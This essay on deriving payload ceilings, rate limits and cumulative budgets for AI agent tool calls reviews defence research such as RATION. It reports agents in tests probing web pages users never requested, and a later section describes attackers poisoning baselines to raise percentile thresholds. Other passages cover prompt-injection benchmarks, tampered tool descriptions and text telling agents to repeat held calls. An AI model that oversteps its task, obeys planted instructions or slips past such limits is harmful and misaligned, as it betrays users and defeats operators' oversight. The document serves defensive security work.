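Suppose an operator sets a payload ceiling of 20 KB and a rate limit of 10 calls a minute. A thief who stays just inside both can send

20 KB × 10 × 1,440 = 288 MB a day.

Together, the two limits permit roughly 120 times the daily traffic of the agent in the example log, although each looks reasonable on its own. The size ceiling is close to the p99 of the log's 10,000 messages, and many agents exceed 10 calls a minute when they are busy. But this agent sends only about 714 messages a day, averaging 3.3 KB each, for a total of about 2.4 MB a day.

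A cumulative budget closes this gap, and the operator should compute it from logged daily totals. Multiplying the p99 of a single message by 714 messages gives 14.6 MB, six times the ordinary total, because it treats every message as unusually large. Large and small messages partly offset each other over a day, so if sizes are independent and the agent always sends 714 messages, the p99 of the daily total is only about 2.6 MB. Real totals vary more because some days are busier than others, but even a 5 MB budget would reduce the thief's maximum by a factor of nearly 60.

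Two weeks of logs contain only 14 daily totals, so it takes a long time to collect enough of them. If the days are alike and independent, the next day's total has a 1 in 15 chance of exceeding the largest of those 14. A daily budget set at that largest total would therefore interrupt ordinary work about once every two weeks. The budget needs generous headroom above that total, and the operator should check that the logs include any month-end peak.

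A daily budget that resets at midnight has the same flaw as any fixed window. If the budget is 5 MB, a thief can send 10 MB in the minutes around the reset. A token bucket can prevent this if each token stands for a byte, a common variation according to the textbook chapter. A bucket that holds 2 MB and refills at 3 MB a day permits at most 5 MB in any 24 hours.

### Budgets per task, session and destination

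An operator can also set a budget for each task, as Du and colleagues do, which gives many more observations than a daily budget. The data from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues show the totals for coding agents. In their data, a request is one task from the user, and a session is a conversation that can contain many requests.

| Tool calls in | Median | Average | p90 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one request | 2 | 10.8 | 30 | 113 |
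| one session | 25 | 101.4 | 176 | 1,438 |

A budget of 30 calls per request would interrupt about one request in ten, which most developers would find intolerable. A budget of 113 would interrupt about 390 of the roughly 39,000 requests in the data, or about nine per developer over eight months. But the median request needs only two calls, so an attacker who took over a typical request would have 111 left. Separate budgets for different types of task would help if the gateway can identify in advance which requests are likely to be short.

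The session budget should also come from the session totals. The p99 for requests in a session is 137, and multiplying that by 113 calls per request gives 15,481 calls, almost 11 times the logged p99 for calls per session. These numbers may not transfer to other agents, since they come from researchers' own use of two coding tools. The method needs only a task identifier and a session identifier in each log entry.

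When budgets are set per session, anyone who can start a new session gets a new budget. Some sessions also stay open for days, and in the same data the longest 1% lasted more than 206 hours. A session budget therefore needs a second budget tied to something an attacker can't easily replace, such as the agent's credential or the user's account.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal computes budgets for spending on language models. Its gateway keeps a running total of spending for each user and each model over the current day, week and month. To check a budget, the gateway adds up the totals that the budget covers and divides by the limit. When the result reaches 1, the gateway can block further requests until the period ends. A new budget immediately counts money already spent in the period, because the gateway was already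 keeping the totals. Workflows that involve several users can have their own budget, and whichever limit a request reaches first applies.

The same design would suit tool calls, with a running total of bytes for each agent, tool and destination. PayPal's option to pause a user for a fixed time instead of blocking them would be a poor choice against theft, because the pause happens only once per period and so doesn't cap the total.

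When a budget limits the total data that tools return, the gateway can measure each result only after the call has run. Zuplo handles this for model usage by letting the current response through and counting it against the budget for later calls. An agent can then exceed its budget by one response, or by several if it makes calls in parallel. Capping the size of each result keeps the excess small.

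For tools that send data out, the operator can total the bytes sent to each destination per day and base each regular recipient's budget on its own history. New destinations have no history, and it is better to make them all share one budget. If each new address had its own budget of even 100 KB, a thief could send 50 MB by using 500 addresses. The operator can compute the shared budget from the log by totaling the bytes that the agent sent each day to destinations it had never used before.

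## Do percentile thresholds stop attacks without stopping ordinary work?

A payload ceiling at p99 stops 1% of ordinary calls by design, and a task that makes many calls has many chances to hit it. Suppose the gateway blocks every call above the ceiling and the sizes of calls are independent. The chance that an ordinary task of *m* calls meets at least one wrongful stop is then

1 − 0.99^*m*,

which is 26% for a task of 30 calls. At p99.9 it is 3%. To interrupt only 1% of 30-call tasks, the operator would need roughly p99.97. To be 95% confident that the log contains even one call above that level would take almost 9,000 calls.

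Calls within a task often resemble each other, which lowers the share of tasks that have a call blocked, but 30-call tasks still average 0.3 calls above p99. If large calls come in batches of five, such as five reports sent one after another, about 6% of tasks contain a batch. If a task's calls are either all large or all small, only 1% of tasks are affected, but every call in those tasks fails. The same kind of task may also fail every time, so an agent that has to send one very long report each month might never be able to send it.

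Setting a limit on a task's total, rather than on each call, keeps false alarms from multiplying with the number of calls. A limit at the p95 of calls per task interrupts about 5% of ordinary tasks, however many calls a typical task makes. Three such limits on different totals would together interrupt between 5% and 15%, probably nearer 5%, because tasks with many calls also tend to use many tokens.

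### How RATION sets and enforces its limits

Of the systems that limit task totals, RATION, built by Du and colleagues at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, has been tested in the most detail. A language model first sorts past user requests into a few task categories, which for a shopping agent include purchases, order management and account management. For each category, RATION records three totals per run: all tool calls, tokens, and "write/execute" calls, which change stored data or contact a third party. It sets the threshold for each total at the nearest-rank p95 across the category's runs, and puts every tool that appeared in those runs on the category's allow-list.

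When a request arrives, a language model assigns it a category and extracts any explicit constraints, such as a named recipient or a maximum number of emails. Ordinary software then checks each call and blocks those that break an explicit constraint or use a tool outside the allow-list. If a call would exceed a learned threshold, the software only holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request. The agent can propose the call again if the task needs it, and the threshold rises by half after each hold so that the agent can continue.

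To calibrate the limits, Du and colleagues ran each benchmark's requests without attacks. They divided the requests into five groups and tested each group with categories and limits computed from the other four. This procedure, called five-fold cross-fitting, prevents a request from affecting the limits it is tested against.

### Results on four benchmarks

The benchmarks give an agent ordinary requests in a simulated environment and plant malicious instructions in the material it reads. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's request, measured with and without attacks. Each table cell gives the result without a defence, then the result with RATION.

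| Benchmark | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Utility under attack probably rose because an agent that doesn't follow the planted instructions is more likely to finish the user's task. Only one of the 13 other defences in the comparison had lower attack success on DTap. It restricts each task to a set of tools chosen in advance, which cut attack success to 11.2% but also sharply reduced utility under attack, to 27.3%.

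The thresholds probably do hinder ordinary work, but the effect looks small. Du and colleagues also repeated the tests five times, limiting DTap to its Telecom domain, where the agent handles customer accounts. On average, utility without attacks fell from 69.3% to 61.7% on AgentDyn, from 87.9% to 84.2% on AgentDojo and from 74.5% to 71.6% on Telecom. It didn't change on ASB. The standard deviation between repeated runs was at most 2 percentage points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop on AgentDyn in particular.

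Du and colleagues used GPT-5.4 on DTap but the older GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. Without any defence, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDyn and 0.2% on AgentDojo, so a defence had almost nothing to reduce. The results on those two benchmarks therefore show how well RATION protects a model that is easy to mislead, but not how much it would add to one that already resists these attacks.

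### What the learned thresholds add

Most of RATION's protection comes from its other controls. Du and colleagues switched the controls on one after another, with the learned thresholds last.

| Controls in use | Telecom: attack success | Telecom: utility under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Explicit constraints on single calls | 17.2% | 79.3% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
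| + explicit limits on totals | 14.7% | 78.5% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| + tool allow-list | 6.4% | 77.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| + learned thresholds | 6.4% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Attack success on AgentDyn fell by 52.3 percentage points, and the learned thresholds account for 4.5 of them. They stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. But they also lowered utility under attack by 6.3 points, so for every 1,000 attacked runs, they prevented 45 successful attacks and left 63 more user requests unfinished. The loss is unlikely to be a fluke of one run, because Du and colleagues tested the full system on AgentDyn with several percentiles, models and histories, and utility under attack never exceeded 59.7%. Perhaps the agent sometimes abandons a necessary call when the software prompts it to reconsider.

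On Telecom, the thresholds had no effect on attack success. Utility rose by about two points, which is close to the normal variation between runs.

Because the thresholds always came last, this experiment measures only what they add to the other controls. They might do much more on their own. In paired runs of the same AgentDyn requests, attacked agents made more tool calls and more write/execute calls, and used more tokens, than agents that weren't under attack. Some of the attacks that the explicit constraints stopped would probably have crossed a threshold too. Nobody has tested the thresholds alone, and that test matters most to an operator who has a log but can't extract reliable constraints from user requests.

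When attacks are rare, thresholds may stop more ordinary tasks than attacks. Suppose attackers target one task in 1,000. Among a million tasks, thresholds that worked as they did on AgentDyn would prevent 45 successful attacks, while each percentage point of utility lost on ordinary tasks would mean about 10,000 fewer completed tasks. Adding the thresholds on AgentDyn lowered utility without attacks from 70.0% to 63.3%, but the difference is four requests out of 60, so the true loss is very uncertain. It would have to be far below one point for the thresholds to prevent more attacks than ordinary tasks. An operator might still accept a larger loss if one successful attack could empty a customer database.

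### Why the choice of percentile barely mattered

Du and colleagues compared limits set at p80, p95 and the maximum on AgentDyn and Telecom. Attack success varied by no more than 0.4 points across the three settings, and utility without attacks was highest on both at p80, the strictest. Both results are unexpected, since a lower percentile should stop more attacks and interrupt more ordinary work.

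The three settings probably gave similar results on AgentDyn because they often produced the same number. The benchmark has 20 requests in each of its three domains, so four of the five groups together contain 16 requests per domain. Du and colleagues split these into four or five main categories per domain, so a typical category has three or four requests. The nearest-rank p95 is the maximum whenever there are fewer than 20 runs, and p80 is the maximum whenever there are fewer than five. Unless they ran each request several times, the p95 and the maximum were identical in every category, and p80 was identical to both in many of them. The small differences in the results would then mostly be noise.

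On Telecom, the thresholds didn't reduce attack success at p95, so moving them was unlikely to make much difference. The mild response also matters, because the agent can repeat a held call and continue. This doesn't mean that an operator with thousands of logged calls can pick any percentile, especially for a hard block.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) found a clearer trade-off between safety and task completion. It gives an agent's workflow a risk budget and uses a quantile cutoff to set how heavily rare, high-risk cases count. With all four models tested, a larger budget or a lower cutoff let the agent complete more tasks but made it less safe. A small budget could reject ordinary runs. These limits apply to risk, not call counts, so the recommended cutoff of about 0.95 doesn't carry over to a payload ceiling.

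### Attacks and failures outside the thresholds

Du and colleagues also tested attacks designed with knowledge of RATION, again on Telecom. One used a fixed text that told the agent to answer yes and repeat the call if a checkpoint asked whether the action was necessary. This attack succeeded in 0.6% of runs, compared with 9.0% without a defence. This suggests that it isn't trivial to talk an agent through a hold, although the other controls were also active and may explain the result.

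Two automated methods did better, succeeding in 12.0% and 15.7% of cases. They revised the attack text over as many as 200 runs per task, using feedback that included which calls RATION had blocked or held. Every success relied on altering a tool's description, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one task, the user asked for the amount due on an internet bill. The attacker had added a false rounding rule to the billing tool's description, and the agent reported $80.00 instead of $75.89. This fraud required no extra calls, so no threshold on calls could have caught it. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before the agent saw them, both methods' success rates fell to 1.2%.

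RATION also helped in cases with no attacker. In 12 web tasks where the requested page was missing, agents behaved unsafely in ten without RATION and in none with it. Most of the unsafe behavior was probing other pages that the user hadn't asked for. In 18 tasks where a server refused requests because of its rate limit, unsafe behavior fell from two tasks to none. Du and colleagues credit the limits on accumulated activity, which is plausible because these agents keep trying new things after an error. But all the controls were active here too, so the results don't isolate the effect of those limits, and the samples are small.

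Policies built from a history that doesn't represent real work can stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. Du and colleagues built another set of policies from requests invented by a language model. Attack success changed by less than one percentage point on every benchmark, but utility without attacks fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB. The tool allow-list may have caused much of this drop, since it blocks calls outright and the invented requests may not have used every tool that real users need.

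Neither the main tests nor the appendices include a limit on bytes per call or a history that an attacker has poisoned.

### Token budgets in Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* tests learned limits against attacks that waste tokens. The software divides each task into steps and gives every step the same token budget. It finds the most tokens any one step needed in each training task and takes the 95th percentile (p95) of those maximums. It then adjusts the result using a five-fold check on held-out tasks and adds a 2% margin.

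These budgets did little harm to ordinary work. The comparison agent used the same division into steps but had no budgets. On 127 test tasks, each agent had a success rate of 76% with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the rate was 86% with budgets and 83% without. In individual domains, the agent with budgets did anywhere from five percentage points worse to ten points better.

The defence saved more when the attack pushed usage further above normal. With Qwen, a malicious 512 KiB tool result raised average use to 913,000 tokens per task without the defence and about 211,000 with it. Fake timeout errors raised use to only 218,000 tokens, and the defence reduced that by 5%. Each error was 256 bytes long and there were at most four per task, so these runs probably looked much like ordinary ones. The large savings came partly from the budgets and partly from the software shortening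 the conversation history between steps and limiting the size of tool results.

Recovery after a stop turned out to be very important. When a step runs out of budget or shows signs of a loop, the software can rebuild its context from verified facts and try again. Each run allows at most three such attempts, which share a reserve of 10% of the overall token cap. The table shows how many attacked tasks succeeded with and without this recovery.

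| Attack | With recovery | Without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted text added repeatedly to the conversation | 58% | 21% |
| Oversized tool result | 64% | 23% |
| Fake timeout errors | 55% | 31% |

RATION's holds and this recovery procedure both give the agent a way to continue after it crosses a limit. Their modest effect on ordinary work is therefore poor evidence that a gateway that simply refuses the call would disrupt work as little.

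### Attacks that fit under the limit

A threshold can leave ample room for ordinary work in one set of tasks and still be too strict in another. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious tools that return inflated results, which the agent's software resends to the model at every turn. In the paper's main test, no ordinary session cost more than $0.025, while 51 of 69 attack sessions cost more than $0.10. A cap of $0.10 would have allowed four times the highest ordinary cost and still caught about three-quarters of the attacks.

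But when Zhang and colleagues applied that fixed cap to 24 other workflows, only 13 succeeded. A policy that released more money as the task progressed allowed 22 to succeed and interrupted none. The fixed cap didn't come from a percentile, but a cap set at any percentile of the ordinary sessions in the main test would have been stricter still, at $0.025 or less. The cap was probably too low because those sessions were shorter or cheaper than the later workflows. An operator who collects a baseline during a quiet fortnight could set a cap too low for the same reason.

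The remaining 18 attack sessions stayed under the cap, and an attacker who learns roughly where a limit is can aim to stay below it. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tested caps on tokens per session and on tool calls against an attack that makes agents waste resources on long chains of calls. The caps limited worst-case resource use, but the attack still had a high success rate against most models even when the caps were tight, because it used as much of the remaining budget as it could.

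*Beyond Max Tokens* also tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The threshold was the highest perplexity among ordinary tool descriptions. The attack's messages stayed well below that threshold, so the filter was ineffective.

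## How can an attack raise the percentile meant to catch it?

An attacker who gets calls into the log before the operator computes a limit can influence it, instead of having to accept the number the operator chose. If slightly more than 1% of the logged calls are thefts of large files, a p99 payload ceiling will be the size of a stolen file.

### How attack calls get into the baseline

An attacker can poison a baseline with calls that do no harm themselves. Suppose an agent answers customers' emails, and a thief wants it to send out the customer list. The thief could first spend two weeks asking for copies of long contracts, which the agent is right to send. Those requests raise the limit, and the later theft stays under it. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* describes the general technique, in which attackers plant crafted examples in a detector's training data so that it treats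 their behaviour as normal.

Poisoning can also happen by accident, if an attack is already under way when the observation window opens. Some definitions, such as NHI Management Group's *Baseline Poisoning*, cover only deliberate influence, but the accidental kind is an old problem in network security. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) calls it common among products that learn a profile of normal activity. Writing about agents, Ben Naim notes that a behaviour seen once in the window could be a legitimate edge case or the first event of an attack, and that no minimum frequency can distinguish the two.

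The distinction matters mostly to someone reviewing the log. A reviewer may recognise thefts by their content or destination, but a deliberate poisoner can choose calls that look like ordinary work.

Both kinds of poisoning require that the attacker can cause logged calls and that the operator uses the log without checking it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe the first condition as permission to "append". The attacker can add new records by sending traffic but can't edit existing ones. This condition is easy to meet when the agent reads email from strangers. The second is also easy to meet, because few people will read through 10,000 messages from a single tool.

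An existing ceiling doesn't necessarily prevent poisoning. If the operator's baseline includes calls that the gateway refused for exceeding an older ceiling, which is otherwise good practice, an attacker can raise the next ceiling with calls that never went through. Counting identical calls once helps only if the attacker doesn't vary the text.

### How many attack calls it takes

Suppose the log holds *n* ordinary calls and *m* attack calls, and every attack call is larger than every ordinary one. In the sorted log, the attack calls take the last *m* positions, from *n* + 1 upwards. With the percentile *p* written as a fraction, such as 0.99, the nearest-rank rule picks position ⌈*p*(*n* + *m*)⌉. That position belongs to an attack call when

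*p*(*n* + *m*) > *n*, or equivalently *m*/(*n* + *m*) > 1 − *p*.

The contamination share, *m*/(*n* + *m*), is the fraction of baseline calls that are attack calls. For p99, it has to exceed 1%.

A statistic's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move it without bound. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives a standard definition from Donoho and Huber, in which arbitrary values are added to a clean sample, much as an attacker adds calls to a log. According to *When large n is not enough* (2015), the breakdown point of a percentile is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. For p99 that is 1%, which is the share needed to push it up, while pushing it down to zero would take 99%.

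The table shows what happens to the example log of 10,000 messages when an attacker adds calls of 5 MB.

| Attack calls added | Contamination share | Position of p99 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9,900 | 20.5 KB |
| 10 | 0.10% | 9,910 | 21.3 KB |
| 50 | 0.50% | 9,950 | 26 KB |
| 90 | 0.89% | 9,990 | 44 KB |
| 101 | 1.00% | 10,000 | about 90 KB |
| 102 | 1.01% | 10,001 | 5 MB |

With up to 101 attack calls, the p99 ceiling is still the size of an ordinary message. The attack calls move it further up the list of ordinary sizes, whether they are 500 KB or 5 MB. At 101 calls, p99 is the size of the largest ordinary message, and the next attack call raises it to 5 MB.

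The ceiling more than doubles before the breakdown point, so a contamination share below 1% isn't safe. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) propose measuring the smallest share of the data that someone has to change to move a statistic by a chosen amount. They introduce this threshold breakdown point because the classical breakdown point is pessimistic, since it considers only unlimited damage. For a payload ceiling, the threshold version is less reassuring than the classical one, because a modest increase may be enough for a thief.

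A modest increase is also harder to notice. Over two weeks, 102 extra calls add only about seven a day to the usual 714, but at 5 MB each they add 510 MB to a log that would otherwise total about 33 MB. Anyone checking the daily volume would see that. If the attacker instead sent 98 messages of 60 KB, the ceiling would triple to 60 KB, and the total volume would rise by only 18%.

An attacker can also try to lower the ceiling so that it blocks ordinary work, but this is much less efficient. Adding 10,000 tiny messages to the example log would lower p99 only to 15.6 KB, and the ceiling would then block 2% of ordinary messages instead of 1%.

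In small logs, a single attack call can set the p99. With 98 ordinary calls and one attack call, 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, which rounds up to position 99, the attack call. With 99 ordinary calls and one attack call, the position is exactly 99, the largest ordinary call. Splitting the log into groups therefore helps the attacker. If 10,000 calls fall into 200 groups of about 50, the attacker can choose a group and set its limit with one call. Even in a group of 299 ordinary calls, the minimum for a reasonably safe p99, four attack calls are enough.

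The same condition applies when the operator counts something other than bytes. The ticket agent's two-week log has 840 active minutes, so nine additional minutes of unusually heavy traffic would set the p99 of calls per minute. A burst of thousands of calls within one minute adds only one value to the log, which gives some protection. A daily budget based on the largest of 14 daily totals has no such protection, because one day of unusually heavy traffic sets it.

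### What interpolation changes

Linear interpolation can let part of a single large call into the percentile when the nearest-rank rule ignores it. In a log of 100 calls, the interpolated position of p99 is

1 + 99 × 0.99 = 99.01,

so the result lies 1% of the way from the 99th call to the 100th. If the 100th is a 5 MB attack call, that 1% adds about 50 KB. With messages like those in the example log, the largest of 99 ordinary calls would typically be about 23 KB, and the interpolated p99 would be about 73 KB. The nearest-rank p99 would still be 23 KB. And since the attack call can be any size, so can the increase: a 500 MB call would add about 5 MB.

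In smaller logs, interpolation reduces an attack's effect on the percentile but doesn't prevent it. With 49 ordinary calls and one of 5 MB, the nearest-rank p99 is 5 MB and the interpolated p99 is about half that. In large logs, the choice of method hardly matters. With 10,000 ordinary calls, both p99 values stay within the ordinary range when 101 attack calls are added, and rise above it at 102.

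### Why a higher percentile is easier to poison

A higher percentile interrupts fewer ordinary tasks, but it also has a lower breakdown point. The table compares nearest-rank thresholds on the example log. An attacker takes over a threshold by making it equal to the size of an attack call.

| Threshold | Ordinary calls stopped, of 10,000 | Attack calls needed to take it over | Largest clean log that one attack call can take over |
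|---|---|---|---|
| p95 | 500 | 527 | 18 calls |
| p99 | 100 | 102 | 98 calls |
| p99.9 | 10 | 11 | 998 calls |
| p99.97 | 3 | 4 | 3,332 calls |
| Largest value | 0 | 1 | any size |

To raise a p99 ceiling, an attacker needs only slightly more than 1% of the logged calls, the share the operator is willing to stop by mistake. The ceiling leaves the largest 1% of logged calls above it, and in a clean log those are ordinary calls. If attack calls make up that 1% instead, every ordinary call fits under the ceiling and none are stopped by mistake. An operator who judges the ceiling by the number of complaints would then think it was working unusually well.

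A longer log raises the number of calls an attacker needs but not the share of traffic. With 100,000 ordinary messages, it takes 1,011 attack calls to control p99. That stops an attacker who can make only a few dozen calls, but not one who causes 2% of the traffic every day, because their share stays at 2% however long the log is.

Setting the ceiling at a multiple of a lower percentile partly avoids the trade-off. In the example log, a ceiling at twice p99 stops only slightly more ordinary messages than one at p99.9, but an attacker needs 102 calls to take it over instead of 11. Four times p95 gives almost the same ceiling, and an attacker needs 527 calls to take it over. The same reasoning leads to a multiple of the median, which has a breakdown point of 50%, meaning an attacker would have to supply about half the logged calls to control it. However, the multiplier also amplifies a successful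 attack. If an attacker captures p99 with 5 MB calls, doubling it gives a ceiling of 10 MB.

### Why the average plus three standard deviations is fragile

Another common rule sets the threshold at the average plus three standard deviations. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give both the average and the standard deviation a breakdown point of 0% in large samples, because one extreme value can move either by any amount.

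To see how this affects a payload ceiling, suppose a log of *N* calls contains one call of size *X*, so large that the others are close to zero in comparison. The average is then *X*/*N* and the sample standard deviation is *X*/√*N*, so the ceiling is

*X* × (1/*N* + 3/√*N*).

Doubling the attack call's value, *X*, doubles the ceiling, however long the log is. In a log of 10,001 calls, the ceiling is about 3% of *X*. In a log of ten calls, it is 105% of *X*, so the attack call falls below the ceiling it raised.

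In fact, no call in a log of ten can ever be three sample standard deviations above the average. Shiffler showed that the largest value in a sample of *N* can be at most

(*N* − 1)/√*N*

standard deviations above it. For ten values the maximum is 9/√10 = 2.85, and it first passes 3 with 11 values. An operator who looks for outliers in a small log with this rule will find none, whatever the log contains. The rule can still catch a new call if the operator leaves that call out when computing the average and standard deviation, but not one that is already in the baseline.

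The next table applies several rules to the example log, first clean and then with attack calls of 5 MB.

| Rule | Clean log | One attack call | 102 attack calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × average | 6.6 KB | 7.6 KB | 107 KB |
| p95 | 10.4 KB | 10.4 KB | 11.5 KB |
| Average + 3 standard deviations | 16.3 KB | 154 KB | 1.55 MB |
| p99 | 20.5 KB | 20.6 KB | 5 MB |
| p99.9 | 44 KB | 45 KB | 5 MB |
| Largest value + 5% | about 95 KB | 5.25 MB | 5.25 MB |

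One attack call raises a ceiling set at the average plus three standard deviations more than ninefold, but hardly moves p99. With 102 attack calls in the log, however, that ceiling would still stop a 5 MB theft, while p99 would not. Attack calls that are all the same size have to make up about 10% of the log, or 1,100 calls, before the ceiling reaches that size.

Which rule is worse in practice depends on whether the attacker can send calls much larger than the planned theft, so the breakdown point alone can't answer the question. A single call of 166 MB would raise the standard-deviation ceiling to 5 MB. If the gateway also enforced a fixed maximum of 1 MB, as in Microsoft's draft, and kept anything larger out of the baseline, one call at that maximum would raise the ceiling only to 36 KB. That is still more than double the clean value, and sending one call is far easier than sending the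 90 or so needed to double p99.

### How attack calls hide one another

Trying to remove outliers from the log before computing the percentile can fail, because outliers can distort the test meant to find them. Statisticians call this masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate it with five measurements of a length, one of which has a misplaced decimal point and reads 63.1 instead of 6.31. The error raises the average from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations above the average, the maximum for five values under Shiffler's formula, so a rule that flags anything more than 2.5 standard deviations away would miss it.

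Suppose the operator removes every call more than three standard deviations above the average, then takes p99 of the rest. This works against the 102 calls of 5 MB, which all lie above the 1.55 MB cutoff. The attacker can get around it by making 102 calls of 100 KB and one of 50 MB. The 50 MB call raises the cutoff to about 1.5 MB and is the only call above it. After the operator removes it, the 102 smaller attack calls remain in the log, and p99 is 100 KB, five times its clean value.

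A second pass would catch these messages, because the cutoff falls to about 36 KB once the huge one is gone. But repeated passes can stop too early. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test* gives an example with 54 values, where the largest is 3.12 standard deviations above the average, just below the test's cutoff of 3.16. A procedure that tests one value at a time and stops at the first value below the cutoff would report no outliers. NIST's generalised test continues past that point. After it removes the two largest values, the third largest is 3.18 standard deviations above the new average, which exceeds the new cutoff of 3.14, so the test reports all three as outliers.

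Removing outliers also does damage when there is no attack. In the clean example log, about 180 ordinary messages lie more than three standard deviations above the average. Removing them lowers p99 from 20.5 to 13.6 KB, so the ceiling stops about 2.8% of ordinary messages instead of 1%. NIST warns that its test assumes roughly normal data and may otherwise detect the shape of the distribution rather than outliers. This warning clearly applies to payload sizes with a heavy tail.

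### Evidence from real systems

A brief search found no documented case of an attacker poisoning the baseline behind an agent's tool-call limits, and no experiment that tried it. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a raised limit produces fewer alerts and the operator has no reason to investigate.

Research on detecting attacks in tool-call traffic often starts with traces already sorted into benign and abnormal. The benchmark for *TraceAegis* (2025), a system that looks for tool calls in an unexpected order or with inconsistent content, has thousands of benign traces and two categories of abnormal ones. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that *TraceAegis* scored above 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but needed labelled templates for each scenario. An operator with two weeks of newly collected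 traffic has no such labels, so good results on sorted traces don't show how a detector would perform after learning from a poisoned log.

The closest experiment is on ordinary web traffic. Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that measures how far each web request is from the average of earlier ones and keeps updating that average. For 20 types of attack, they calculated that an attacker would have to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get the attack accepted. They then simulated the attack that required the most traffic. It failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

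These shares are far above the 1% that is enough to control p99, mostly because the detector updates its average only with requests it accepts, so the attacker has to move the average in small steps. An operator who collects a first baseline before any ceiling exists has no such filter, so a 5 MB call enters the log at full size.

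## How far do the median and other robust statistics resist poisoning?

An operator who can't keep attack calls out of the baseline can compute the ceiling from a robust statistic, which a few such calls barely move. The median is the simplest one. An attacker needs 102 calls to control the p99 of the example log, and 10,001 to control its median. But the operator has to add a margin to the median, and can't tell from the median how large that margin should be.

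### Why the breakdown point is one half

When *n* ordinary calls and *m* larger attack calls are sorted from smallest to largest, the nearest-rank median is at position (*n* + *m*)/2, rounded up. The first *n* positions hold ordinary calls, so the median is the size of an ordinary call until *m* exceeds *n*.

The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove a general version. If an attacker can replace calls in a log of *n*, the *j*th smallest size has a breakdown point of

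min(*j* − 1, *n* − *j*)/*n*,

which here means the largest share that the attacker can replace without gaining unlimited control. In a log of 10,000 calls this is 1% for p99 (*j* = 9,900) and 49.99% for the median (*j* = 5,000). No other position does better than the median. In very small logs the figure is noticeably below one half: *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives 40% for the median of ten values.

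A more sophisticated statistic wouldn't resist poisoning much better than the median. Suppose an attacker copies every ordinary call, adds 1 MB to each copy and puts the copies in the log. The sizes in the two halves of the log then have distributions of the same shape, so they don't show which half is genuine. The lecture notes use this idea to prove that the breakdown point stays below one half for any statistic that increases by x when every size increases by x.

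An operator can escape this limit by using knowledge from outside the log. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, note that someone who knows the range of possible values in advance can reach a breakdown point of 100%. A fixed maximum, such as the 1 MB in Microsoft's draft, is one way to use such knowledge. If the computed ceiling is capped at that maximum, no amount of poisoning can raise it above 1 MB.

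### How far the median shifts

The median still moves before it breaks down. Let *e* be the contamination share, and suppose every attack call is above the median. Half of all the calls is a larger fraction of the ordinary ones, so the new median is the clean log's quantile at

0.5/(1 − *e*).

With 10% contamination, the median falls at the 0.556 quantile of the clean data, and in the example it rises from 2.0 to 2.3 KB. It reaches 3.5 KB at 30%, 5.3 KB at 40% and 15.7 KB at 49%.

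Statisticians call a systematic shift like this bias. For any contamination share below one half, the median's bias is bounded, however large the attack calls are. Martin and Zamar (1986), in *Min-Max Bias Robust M-Estimates of Scale*, credit Peter Huber with proving in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any statistic that moves by the same amount as the data when every value is shifted equally.

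### A multiple of the median

The simplest rule based on the median sets the ceiling at a fixed multiple of it. In the example log, ten times the median is 20 KB, which is almost the same as p99 and stops about 1.1% of ordinary messages. With 10% contamination, the ceiling rises only to 23 KB.

The right multiplier depends on how much a tool's message sizes vary. In the example log, the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1. If it were 2, with the same median, a ceiling of ten times the median would stop about 12% of ordinary messages. If it were 0.5, the same ceiling would stop about two in a million and would be three times that tool's p99. So one multiplier can't serve all of an operator's tools. A better rule has to measure the spread as well, using a statistic that is also hard to poison.

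### Adding a robust measure of spread

The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the logged values from their median. For payload sizes it works best on natural logarithms. If *M* is the median of the log sizes, the rule is

ceiling = exp(*M* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD).

The nine emails from earlier have a median of 600 bytes, and five of them are between 400 and 900 bytes, within a factor of 1.5 of the median. The MAD of the logarithms is therefore ln 1.5, or 0.405. Multiplying by 3 × 1.4826 = 4.45 gives 1.80, so the ceiling is 600 × e^1.80, or about 3,640 bytes. The ceiling stays the same if a theft of 1,200,000 bytes replaces the largest email, but it also blocks the original email of 12,000 bytes.

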